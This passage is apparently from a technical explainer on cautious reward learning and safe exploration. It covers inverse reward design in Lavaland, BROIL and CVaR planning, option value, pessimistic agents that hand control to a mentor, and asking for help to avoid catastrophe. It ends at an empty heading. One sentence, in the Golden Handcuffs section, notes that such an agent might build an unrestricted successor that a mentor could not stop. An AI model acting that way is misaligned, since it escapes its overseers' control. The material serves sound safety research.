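Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote and $w$ a candidate for the true weights. A robot that follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment takes some path, and $\tilde\phi$ is the average total of each feature along it, such as the number of grass squares. The probability that Alice writes $\tilde w$ is then

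$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{\sum_{w'} e^{\beta\, w\cdot\phi'}},$$

where $w'$ ranges over all the proxies she could have written, and $\phi'$ is the feature total that each would produce. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. The formula extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to many, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior over $w$.

The candidate $w$ consists of a lava weight $\ell$ and weights $v$ for the other features. The training environment has no lava, so the lava total is zero for every path that any proxy could produce. The product $w\cdot\phi$ therefore equals $v\cdot\phi_v$ in the numerator and in every term of the sum, where $\phi_v$ is the totals of the other features. Since the formula doesn't contain $\ell$, Alice's proxy is no evidence about it, and Rob's belief about lava, given the other weights, stays the same as his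 prior. Krakovna (2018), in *Deep Safety*, describes the resulting robot as finding a lava-avoiding, a lava-indifferent and a lava-seeking reward function equally likely.

The same reasoning applies to features that always occur together. Suppose Rob has two terrain sensors that agree on every training square. Alice's proxy might rely on the second sensor alone, but a proxy that relied on the first would have produced the same behaviour, so Rob can't tell which she would trust if they disagreed. Suppose also that the first sensor reads lava as grass and the second reads it as the target. If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, a lava square could be worth anything from −0.2 to 1, depending on how much weight Alice would give each sensor, while a real target is worth 1 whatever the weights.

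The sum in the denominator takes a lot of computation, because each term requires working out how a robot would behave under a different proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. In the other, the robot follows Alice's proxy in the training environment, treats the resulting feature totals as if they came from $\beta$ demonstrations by an expert, and infers a reward function from them.

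### The planner

Once it has a posterior, the robot draws a set of weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_N$ from it. It scores each path under every vector in the set, keeps the lowest score, and takes the path whose lowest score is highest:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{i}\; w_i\cdot\phi(\xi).$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which takes the minimum separately at each step of the path:

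$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \sum_{s\in\xi}\, \min_{i}\; w_i\cdot\phi(s).$$

The two versions can choose different paths. Suppose two terrains are unfamiliar, red and blue. One candidate reward function gives a penalty of 10 for each red square and none for blue, and the other does the reverse. A path with one square of each has a total penalty of 10 under either candidate, and the first version counts it as 10. The second version counts it as 20, even though neither candidate gives that total. If a detour had a penalty of 15, only the second version would take it.

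In a preliminary comparison, this choice made more difference than any other, and the stricter version was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because a small sample represents the posterior poorly. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each has an independent 10% chance of being dangerous in any one sampled vector. In a sample of 50, each terrain is almost certain to look dangerous in at least one vector, which is enough for the stricter planner to treat all three as dangerous. The chance that at least one of the 50 vectors marks all three as dangerous is only about 5%, so the other planner will usually underestimate how bad a path across all three could be. The stricter planner's extra caution partly makes up for the poor sample, and a better sample would reduce the need for that caution.

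### The experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a world of randomly generated grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often a robot entered at least one lava square.

In two simpler versions, the robot's features directly indicated terrain. Robots that treated the proxy as evidence entered lava less often than robots that followed it literally, both when lava was unforeseen and when it resembled the target on one of two sensors.

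A harder version had no lava indicator. For each square, the robot received 50 numbers drawn from a normal distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one condition, the researchers built her proxy by fitting a linear function to the readings from 1,000 examples of these three terrains. These examples determine only some combinations of the 50 weights, and the reward for lava also depends on others. Some reward functions that penalise lava therefore fit the examples as well as Alice's proxy does, and the cautious robot stayed away from lava, much as it had in the simpler versions.

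In the other condition, a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, and the proxy used its output. Every method did worse here. The classifier had no category for lava, so each lava square got one of those three labels. With several lava squares on the map, at least one was fairly likely to be labeled a target.

The designer was simulated and made only the kind of errors that the inference method assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, for instance, probably no linear function of those values would match what Alice wants, and planning for the worst of a set of wrong candidates would offer little protection. Krakovna reports a related warning from a talk by the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, that some inputs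 make a system arbitrarily confident in a wrong answer. The robot's caution depends on its uncertainty, so the method would not protect a robot that was sure lava was a target.

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, tested the idea in a more realistic setting, with a ground robot in a simulated 3-D village. For the demonstration, a person drove the robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. A standard learner that produced a point estimate learned a weight of −0.3 for grass but left the weight for mud at its starting value of 0. It therefore preferred mud to grass, and on three test routes it spent 31%, 17% and 90% of its time in mud. A Bayesian learner with a nearly uniform prior spent 21%, 0% and 0% of its time there. Its path was 63% longer on the second route and similar in length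 on the other two.

This improvement came from the range of weights the robot's designers allowed, not from caution about uncertainty. Ellis and colleagues' rule gives a terrain the lowest possible weight if the robot's uncertainty about it passes a threshold, and its posterior mean weight otherwise. No terrain passed the threshold in these runs, so the robot always used the posterior mean. It avoided mud because the allowed weights ran from −2 to 1, which makes the mean for an unseen terrain negative. A slightly lower threshold would have given both mud and grass a weight of −2, and the robot would have treated grass, which its driver had deliberately avoided, the same as mud, which its driver had never seen.

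### Worst compared with what?

Worst-case planning has a further difficulty, which expected-reward planning avoids. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between two actions. The following numbers fit their example:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward under candidate A | 10 | 2 |
| Reward under candidate B | 4 | 5 |
| Worst case | 4 | 2 |

The planner picks Action 1. Now redefine the features so that Action 2 has the value zero on all of them. This subtracts 2 from both rewards under candidate A and 5 from both under candidate B:

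| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward under candidate A | 8 | 0 |
| Reward under candidate B | −1 | 0 |
| Worst case | −1 | 0 |

The planner now picks Action 2, even though the difference in reward between the actions is the same as before under each candidate. In general, the planner picks the action whose features are all zero unless every candidate gives the other action a higher reward. Engineers usually choose a feature's zero point for convenience, so a robot's behavior shouldn't depend on that choice.

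The shift doesn't affect the choice of a planner that maximises expected reward, because it adds the same amount to the average of both actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it doesn't change their posterior either. The problem arises when the planner compares a reward under one candidate with a reward under another. Human choices don't determine the absolute level of reward, so the designer has to supply a reference point, an option or an average whose value she sets to zero under every candidate. *The Off-Switch Game* did this by defining the value of doing nothing as 0.

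The reference point also determines what the robot does when it is very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three. If the starting square is worth zero, the robot tends to stay where it is. This is a sensible default on a lawn and a poor one in motorway traffic. If the average feature totals from training are worth zero, the robot tries to reproduce the mix of terrain it would have crossed in training. The third option subtracts

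$$c_i = \log\int e^{w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)}\,d\xi$$

from each path's score under candidate $w_i$, which roughly adjusts for how much reward is available under that candidate. The robot then favours paths that compare well with the alternatives whichever candidate is right.

The training average worked best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the training and test maps were similar, so a robot could usually find a path at test much like one from training. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

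### Lava or gold

The robot avoids lava because the evidence doesn't determine lava's reward, and it would avoid anything else new for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that their planner would also avoid a giant pot of gold. Krakovna makes the same criticism.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argue in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that the right amount of caution depends on the job. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard. But a robot vacuum cleaner that won't cross a patch of red flooring because it could be lava does its job badly. Even a car can be too careful, for instance if it never merges onto a busy highway.

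Worst-case planning also takes little account of how likely each candidate is. A candidate with a posterior probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 and a 99% chance of appearing in a sample of 500. Once it appears, it counts as much as any other candidate. The robot's caution therefore depends on the sample size, which has nothing to do with what Alice wants.

Brown and colleagues' method, BROIL, uses the probabilities. Let $\rho(\pi,R)$ be the return of a policy $\pi$, meaning the total reward it would earn on average if $R$ were the true reward function. Since $R$ is uncertain, so is the return. BROIL chooses the policy that maximises

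$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\rho(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\rho(\pi,R)].$$

The first term is the expected return over the posterior. The second is the CVaR for the worst $1-\alpha$ of the probability, so $\alpha = 0.95$ refers to the worst 5%. For a finite list of candidates, the exact definition is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_\sigma\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\sigma - X,\,0)\big]\right).$$

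With $\lambda = 1$ the planner maximises expected return, and with $\lambda = 0$ it considers only the bad tail.

Suppose that a patch of unfamiliar ground lies between Rob and his target. Each square of it is worth 0 if it is harmless, 2 if it contains gold and −10 if it is lava, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Rob can drive straight across five squares, cut across one corner, or go around. Shorter routes also earn more for speed. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the routes compare as follows:

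| Route | Harmless (0.6) | Gold (0.3) | Lava (0.1) | Expected return | CVaR (worst 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 | 20 | −40 | 8 | −15 |
| Across the corner | 8 | 10 | −2 | 7.6 | 3 |
| Around | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The worst 20% of outcomes for the straight route consist of the 10% chance of lava and another 10% from the harmless case, so its CVaR is (−40 + 10)/2 = −15. The formula gives the same answer at $\sigma = 10$: 10 − 5 × 0.1 × 50 = −15.

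A worst-case planner goes around however much gold there might be, and so does a planner that uses CVaR alone. BROIL also goes around if $\lambda$ is below about 0.43. Between 0.43 and 0.98 it cuts the corner, which gives up very little expected return and avoids most of the danger. Above 0.98 it drives straight across. At $\lambda = 0.5$, Rob would also drive straight across if gold were worth more than about 17 per square.

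Banks often use a simpler measure, value at risk, which is the threshold where the bad tail begins. For the straight route at the same $\alpha$ it is 10, higher than for either alternative, because it doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are. A planner that used it would drive across the possible lava. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is also intractable in general, whereas Brown and colleagues turn BROIL into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

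### What BROIL chose

Brown and colleagues first applied BROIL to a factory that must decide when to replace expensive machine parts. Leaving an ageing machine alone is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very costly. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and $\alpha = 0.99$, the planner with $\lambda = 1$ never replaced anything. At $\lambda = 0$ it always replaced parts in the oldest of four stages and sometimes did so in the middle two. Intermediate settings gave up a little expected return for a large improvement in the tail.

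As the decision to replace parts only some of the time illustrates, CVaR here applies only to uncertainty about the reward function. The return under each reward function is already an average over everything else that could happen, so a 1% chance of driving into lava lowers a policy's expected return by just 1% of the lava penalty, even under a reward function that rates lava as a disaster. Protecting against bad luck as well as a wrong reward function requires a different calculation.

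In their second experiment, Brown and colleagues ran BROIL with two reference points on a grid of white and red squares. The demonstrator visited only white squares, so the penalty for red was unclear. When returns were measured in absolute terms, the planner at its most cautious setting took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too and the longer route crossed more of them. When returns were measured relative to the demonstrator's, the planner at that setting avoided red altogether. The posterior and $\lambda$ were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the reference point.

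BROIL beat two earlier methods on both expected return and CVaR in this experiment. That is unsurprising, because Brown and colleagues calculated those scores from the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against. The result doesn't show that BROIL would do better under a reward function that the posterior had missed.

### Learning from three comparisons

The linear program needs a complete list of states and a known model of how actions change them. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement with PG-BROIL, a version that improves a policy by trial and error. In each round the robot acts, and the algorithm scores its behaviour under every sampled reward function. It then adjusts the policy, giving extra weight to the reward functions under which the policy does worst. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\alpha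 = 0.95$, reward functions in the worst 5% count six times as much, relative to their probability, as the rest.

Javed and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of a grey border. One of them steered the robot to produce demonstrations, and the learner received just three comparisons between pairs of them. The features were being in the white area, being in the grey area and picking up trash. Being in the white area went along with the preferred behaviour in the comparisons, although it wasn't the reason for the preferences. The averages over episodes of 100 steps were:

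| What the robot optimised | Trash collected | Steps in the grey area |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the preferred demonstrations | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| The maximum-likelihood reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| The posterior mean | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PG-BROIL with $\lambda = 0.8$ | 8.4 | 0.1 |

Planning cautiously made this robot more active. The maximum-likelihood reward function gave a small bonus for being in the white area, and Javed and colleagues suspect that the robot optimizing it stayed there to collect the bonus instead of picking up trash. Under the posterior mean, a step in the white area was worth about as much as a piece of trash. But many of the sampled reward functions gave the white area a negative weight, so a robot that just stayed there did badly under them. Picking up trash helped under all the likely candidates. Worst-case reasoning leads to inaction only if inaction is safe under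 every candidate, which it wasn't here.

The gap may overstate how well PG-BROIL protects against a wrong reward function. Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of $\lambda$ they tried. Even under the posterior mean, a robot would gain by picking up trash as long as it could stay in the white area, so a perfect optimiser would probably have collected more than 1.6 pieces. Part of PG-BROIL's advantage may be that it gave the training process a clearer signal.

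### Whose attitude to risk?

*RCSP* (2026) extends these methods to steering a robot among moving obstacles, using a posterior and a measure of tail risk. The robot's reward is known, but where the obstacles will go is uncertain. The paper claims safety only when the robot's model of the obstacles is correct, and BROIL needs the same qualification about its posterior over rewards.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) points out that CVaR makes the planner sensitive to risk but doesn't model how the person giving feedback feels about risk. Suppose a robot's shortcut saves a minute but has a 10% chance of bumping into furniture, and its owner rejects it. A learner that assumes people maximise expected utility will conclude that a bump is at least as bad as losing ten minutes. But people often give small probabilities too much weight. If the owner treats 10% as 20%,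 the same choice shows only that a bump is at least as bad as losing five minutes.

A learner that makes this mistake overestimates how much the owner dislikes bumps, and a planner that then applies CVaR adds more caution. The paper compares the usual learner with one based on cumulative prospect theory, a model from psychology and economics of how people distort probabilities and weigh losses against gains. The second learner can separate what people value from how they respond to chance, so the designer can decide how much extra caution to add.

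### Asking about the unfamiliar ground

BROIL makes Rob more willing to cross unfamiliar ground, but gives him no reason to find out what it is. In the example with three routes, the best expected return without further information is 8. If Rob could learn what the ground was before choosing, he would go around lava and drive straight across anything else, for an expected return of 0.1 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 12.5. The information would raise the expected return by 4.5 for a robot that would otherwise drive straight across, and by 7.5 for one that would otherwise go around.

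Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the main remedy for the pot-of-gold problem. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines such questions with cautious planning. The robot collects a batch of the maps it encounters in use and picks the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most. A person answers by choosing, for each map, which of several reward functions leads to the best behaviour. The robot updates its posterior and carries it over to the next batch. It plans cautiously until the answers establish the reward for a new terrain. In grid-world tests, the robot adapted quickly to features it had not met before.

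Liampas tried two cautious planners. One scores each square by its worst sampled reward, and the other by its average sampled reward minus a multiple of the variance. The second planner can penalise a square because it might be worth more. Suppose one square is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, and another is certainly worth 0. The first square has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so with a multiplier of 0.5 it scores −7.5, and the robot prefers the second square even though the first can't be worse. CVaR doesn't have this flaw, because raising the value of a possible outcome never lowers the CVaR.

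## A learner with a mentor: exploring when some mistakes cannot be undone

A robot that can ask about unfamiliar ground still has to decide what to do before the answer arrives, and some actions would make the answer useless.

### Keeping options open

Suppose an agent has two possible goals, each equally likely to be the right one. Achieving the right goal gives a reward of 10, and achieving the wrong one gives 0. The agent will learn later which is right, whatever it does now. If it commits to a guess it can't undo, its average reward is 5. If it first takes a preparatory step that reduces its reward by 1 but keeps both goals open until it learns which is right, it gets 9. Economists call the value of keeping choices open "option value". It differs from the value of information in the off-switch game because here the agent will get the information anyway and only has to stay able to use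 it.

Now suppose the agent can undo a wrong guess, but doing so reduces its reward by 2. Guessing then earns 10 half the time and 8 the other half, which averages 9, the same as preparing. Preparing is better only if undoing a mistake reduces the reward by more than 2.

More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, $k$ the cost of undoing a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of preparing. Guessing is worth $10 - (1-p)k$ and preparing is worth $10 - c$, so preparing is better when

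$$c < (1-p)\,k.$$

This holds for $k$ up to 10, since an agent wouldn't give up more than 10 to undo a mistake. An agent that is 90% sure of its goal therefore gains nothing from a preparatory step that lowers its payoff by 1, even if its guess is irreversible. If the answer arrives in time with probability $q$, preparing is worth $4 + 5q$, which beats an irreversible guess only when $q$ is above 20%.

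The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Because developed land can't become wilderness again, leaving the land alone and keeping the option to develop it later has an extra value if people expect to learn more about the benefits of preservation. This is true even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

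It is tempting to conclude that anyone who expects to learn more should be more careful now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, showed that this isn't always so. They considered a substance that people can consume in two periods and that may turn out to be toxic. If people consume $c_1$ now and $c_2$ later, and a fraction $\delta$ of the first amount remains in the environment, the damage is $x(\delta c_1 + c_2)$, where $x$ is unknown at first. Research produces a result $y$ before the second period. The problem is to choose $c_1$ to maximise

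$$u(c_1) + \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_{c_2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[v\big(c_2 - x(\delta c_1 + c_2)\big)\,\big|\,y\big]\Big],$$

where $u$ and $v$ measure the benefit in each period.

Better research has two opposite effects on current consumption, $c_1$. People can consume more now because they will be able to cut back if the news is bad. But they will also respond more strongly to the news, which makes the future riskier and gives them a reason to consume less now. Gollier and colleagues found that the second effect is larger only if prudence, $-v'''/v''$, is more than twice risk aversion, $-v''/v'$. When relative risk aversion is a constant $\gamma$, this condition becomes $\gamma < 1$. A society with $\gamma = 0.5$ should therefore consume less now if it expects better research, while a more risk-averse society with $\gamma = 2$ should consume more. The result is essentially the same if people can't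 remove the substance after releasing it.

### When two sources disagree

An agent can keep the right options open only if its posterior includes the right goals. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies what the posterior should be when the evidence conflicts. In the paper's example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. A system that learns from her words could be confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices could be equally confident that she prefers cake. At least one of these systems relies on a bad assumption. Alice may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation.

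Bayes' rule gives poor results here if the learner leaves out such possibilities. Suppose the learner is estimating how much more Alice likes cake than toast. Her words suggest −3 and her choices suggest +3, and the learner assumes that each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior, the posterior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Both estimates are more than four of these standard deviations from the mean, so the learner is almost certain that Alice is nearly indifferent, which neither source suggested. The posterior would have been just as narrow if the two sources had agreed.

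Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the learner should treat the conflict as a sign of misspecification and widen its posterior. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates how an agent would behave under each of the two reward functions. It mixes the two kinds of behaviour in a random proportion, infers a reward function that explains the mixture, and repeats this to build a distribution. They prove that following any reward function in this distribution is at least as good as following the worse of the two originals. A broader variant, MIRD-IF, allows each source to be right about some features and wrong about others.

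The agent then has to balance earning reward now, learning about the reward function and keeping its options open. Existing methods for doing all of this at once are slow and work only where option value is not at stake, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues treated option value separately. They measure the damage that an action $a$ does to the agent's options in state $s$ by

$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\,0\big)\big],$$

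where $Q_r(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent can expect under $r$ after taking $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward minus $\lambda$ times its impact. Earlier methods penalised impact within the reward function, which discouraged any plan that would eventually have a large impact. This agent applies the penalty only when it chooses its next action, so it can start on such a plan and pause just before the step that would close off an option.

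One test of this used a simulated kitchen where the agent can turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or toast, but can't reverse any of these steps. One source valued cake at 3 and the other valued toast at 3, while both valued pasta at 1. If the truth lies between the two sources, the agent should make dough, which can still become either cake or toast, and wait. But if each source is wrong about its favourite dish, Alice wants only pasta, and making dough would use up the flour. With MIRD's posterior the agent made dough, and with the wider MIRD-IF posterior it kept the flour. The wider posterior made the agent more cautious in this test, but whether that caution was useful depends on which kind of error the sources had made.

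Uncertainty can also stop an agent for no good reason. In another test, both sources favoured cake, and six of the seven methods led the agent to bake one. Under the seventh, which assumes normal errors, the posterior left a substantial chance that Alice disliked cake, so the agent didn't bake.

### A pessimistic agent

The agent in the kitchen knows which steps are irreversible. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent may have to learn this, and it can't safely do so by trying everything. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent for this situation, with a mentor who can act in its place. The mentor can be a person or a policy that the designers already trust.

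The agent starts with a countable set of world-models and a prior probability for each. A world-model predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive, given the history so far and the agent's next action. The agent is therefore uncertain about both how the world works and which outcomes earn reward. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule after each step.

To choose an action, the agent ranks the world-models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a threshold $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta_t$. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst case over the set:

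$$\pi^\beta_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu,$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the discounted future reward that policy $\pi$ would earn on average if world-model $\nu$ were correct, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

With four world-models, the choice between a familiar action and a new one might look like this:

| World-model | Posterior probability | Value of the familiar action | Value of the new action |
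|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0 |

At $\beta = 0.85$ the set contains only A and B, and the agent takes the new action. At $\beta = 0.95$ it also contains C, and the agent takes the familiar one. An agent that maximised expected reward would take the new action, which is worth 0.82 on average. The designer uses $\beta$ to set how much influence an unlikely candidate has, whereas in Lavaland that depended on how many samples the robot happened to draw.

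A very pessimistic agent would seldom try anything new, so it would learn little without the mentor. Before each action, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors. Let $X$ be the value of letting that mentor act in that world, and $Y$ the worst-case value of the agent's own plan. The agent hands over control if

$$X > Y + Z,$$

where $Z$ is a random positive number, for example one drawn evenly from 0 to 2. If $X$ is 0.9 and $Y$ is 0.5, the agent hands over with a probability of 20%. It also hands over whenever $Y = 0$, which means that every plan it has could turn out to be worthless.

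Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of handing control to the mentor tends to zero. They give no rate for either result. If the handover probability fell in proportion to $1/t$, it would tend to zero, but the expected number of handovers would still grow without limit.

### Events that have never happened

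Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not yet happened, such as an explosion in a laboratory. Consider a copy of the true world-model that differs in one way: after $E$, the reward is zero forever. Until $E$ happens, the copy and the original make the same predictions, so no experience can make the copy less probable relative to the original. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the copy in the set, any plan that begins by causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose another plan or, if all its plans score zero, hand over to the mentor. The probability that it is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

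$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model and $c_E$ is the prior probability of the copy divided by that of the original.

The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. They only need a set of world-models that includes the copy, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including every model up to some level of computational complexity. But the agent must be very pessimistic. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because the agent would begin with more confidence in the true model. With $w(\mu)$ at 0.5, $1-\beta$ could be fifty times larger.

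The theorem assumes that the agent's set of world-models includes the true one. The results on performance also require that its set of mentor-models include the true mentor and that the rewards it actually receives never fall below a positive minimum. The method is far too slow for practical use. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is tractable only when the set of world-models is very simple, which is when the theorem covers the fewest events.

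The guarantee also covers only the final step that brings an event about. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, in a world where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½. The agent learns to favour heads, so an observer will eventually be 99% sure that the choices aren't those of a fair coin, however high $\beta$ is. This would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. By the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave the last step to the mentor, but the mentor reaches that point only because of the agent's earlier choices. A mentor who would never cause a disaster alone could therefore complete one that the agent had nearly brought about.

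### Caution from expected reward

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar caution from an agent that simply maximises expected reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and potentially a lot to lose. If it thinks there is a probability $p$ of receiving $-L$ forever, its expected value is at most

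$$1 - (L+1)\,p.$$

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. With $L = 999$, a 0.2% chance of permanent loss is enough to trigger this. This is consistent with the result that an expected-reward maximiser with nothing left to learn ignores the spread of its posterior, because the agent's caution comes from the mean. The designers allowed for an enormous loss, which lowers the mean for anything unfamiliar.

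The agent also gives mentors control at random to learn from them. At step $t$ it starts a period of mentor control with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and these periods gradually get longer. Over the first $T$ steps, mentors are in control for on the order of $T^{2/3}\log T$ steps. If the agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step, mentors would be in control just under a fifth of the time around the millionth step and about 3% of the time around the billionth. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. The earlier agent had one mentor and no proven rate of this kind.

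Their safety theorem involves no probability of failure. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event $E$. The agent is never the first to trigger $E$ if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for some constant $C$. Protection against events that take ten more bits to describe therefore requires an $L$ about a thousand times larger. The protection also weakens with precedent, since the agent may cause an event itself once it has happened often enough.

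Ebtekar and Cohen note that no computer can run the agent exactly, and that it avoids good novelties along with bad ones. If an outcome needs abilities that no mentor has, the agent won't achieve it. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who later took control might be unable to stop that successor.

### How often a safe learner must ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gets around the computational problem by replacing the prior over worlds with a measure of similarity. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to an accident with an autonomous weapon. At each step the agent sees a situation $x$, described by $n$ numbers, and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall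 chance is the product of these probabilities across all steps. The agent never observes these probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

What makes learning possible is an assumption called local generalisation. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ is safe in situation $x$, and $\pi^m(x)$ the mentor's action there. For any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

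An answer about one situation is therefore nearly as good in a very similar one. The constant $L$ here measures how quickly advice becomes unreliable as situations become less similar, and is unrelated to the large loss in the previous design.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's behaviour can follow any pattern, an agent that asks about a vanishing share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They divide situations into many small sections and choose at random which action is safe in each. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. The agent then never asks in at least 90% of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of these. With $L = 1$, a wrong guess has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on average. But the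 agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 70,000.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too flexible, which is also the usual condition for learning when mistakes are harmless. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues keeps a weight for each candidate policy and occasionally asks the mentor, at random times, to update the weights. At each step it picks a policy according to these weights. Before taking the action that policy recommends, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor.

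The guarantee bounds the agent's regret, defined here as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Ignoring logarithmic factors, over $T$ steps the regret is at most of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the agent asks at most on the order of $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ questions. As $T$ grows, both the total extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero.

An agent can avoid catastrophe without earning any reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to agents that must also do their job well. The paper illustrates the difficulty with two untried actions, one leading permanently to "Heaven" and the other to "Hell". Without help, an agent can only guess which is which. Some earlier guarantees compare the agent with a good policy only from the states the agent has already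 reached, so an agent in Hell counts as successful because nothing better is available there. The 2025 guarantee instead compares the total reward of the agent and the mentor when each starts from the same place and follows its own path.

The proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every problem of the earlier kind also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The agent never observes how dangerous its actions are, so its behaviour can't depend on the danger, and the same guarantee must hold for every possible danger at once. One such "danger" is ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached. Regret is now the difference in total reward between the mentor and the agent, and both the regret and the number of questions are of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again ignoring logarithms.

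These rates fall very slowly when situations take many numbers to describe. The following shares come from the formulas with all constants set to 1, so they illustrate the trend and don't predict how often a real system would ask:

| Numbers describing a situation ($n$) | Steps ($T$) | Share of steps with a question, 2024 algorithm | Share of steps with a question, 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
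| 1 | One million | 10% | 3% |
| 1 | One trillion | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | One million | 72% | 53% |
| 10 | One trillion | 52% | 28% |

The agent has to ask so often because it starts with no data and may need an answer in every region of the space of situations. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of examples would reduce the number of questions considerably. They also point out that the algorithm must measure similarity perfectly, which means always recognising when a situation is unfamiliar. No current method can do this reliably.

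### Learning without a mentor

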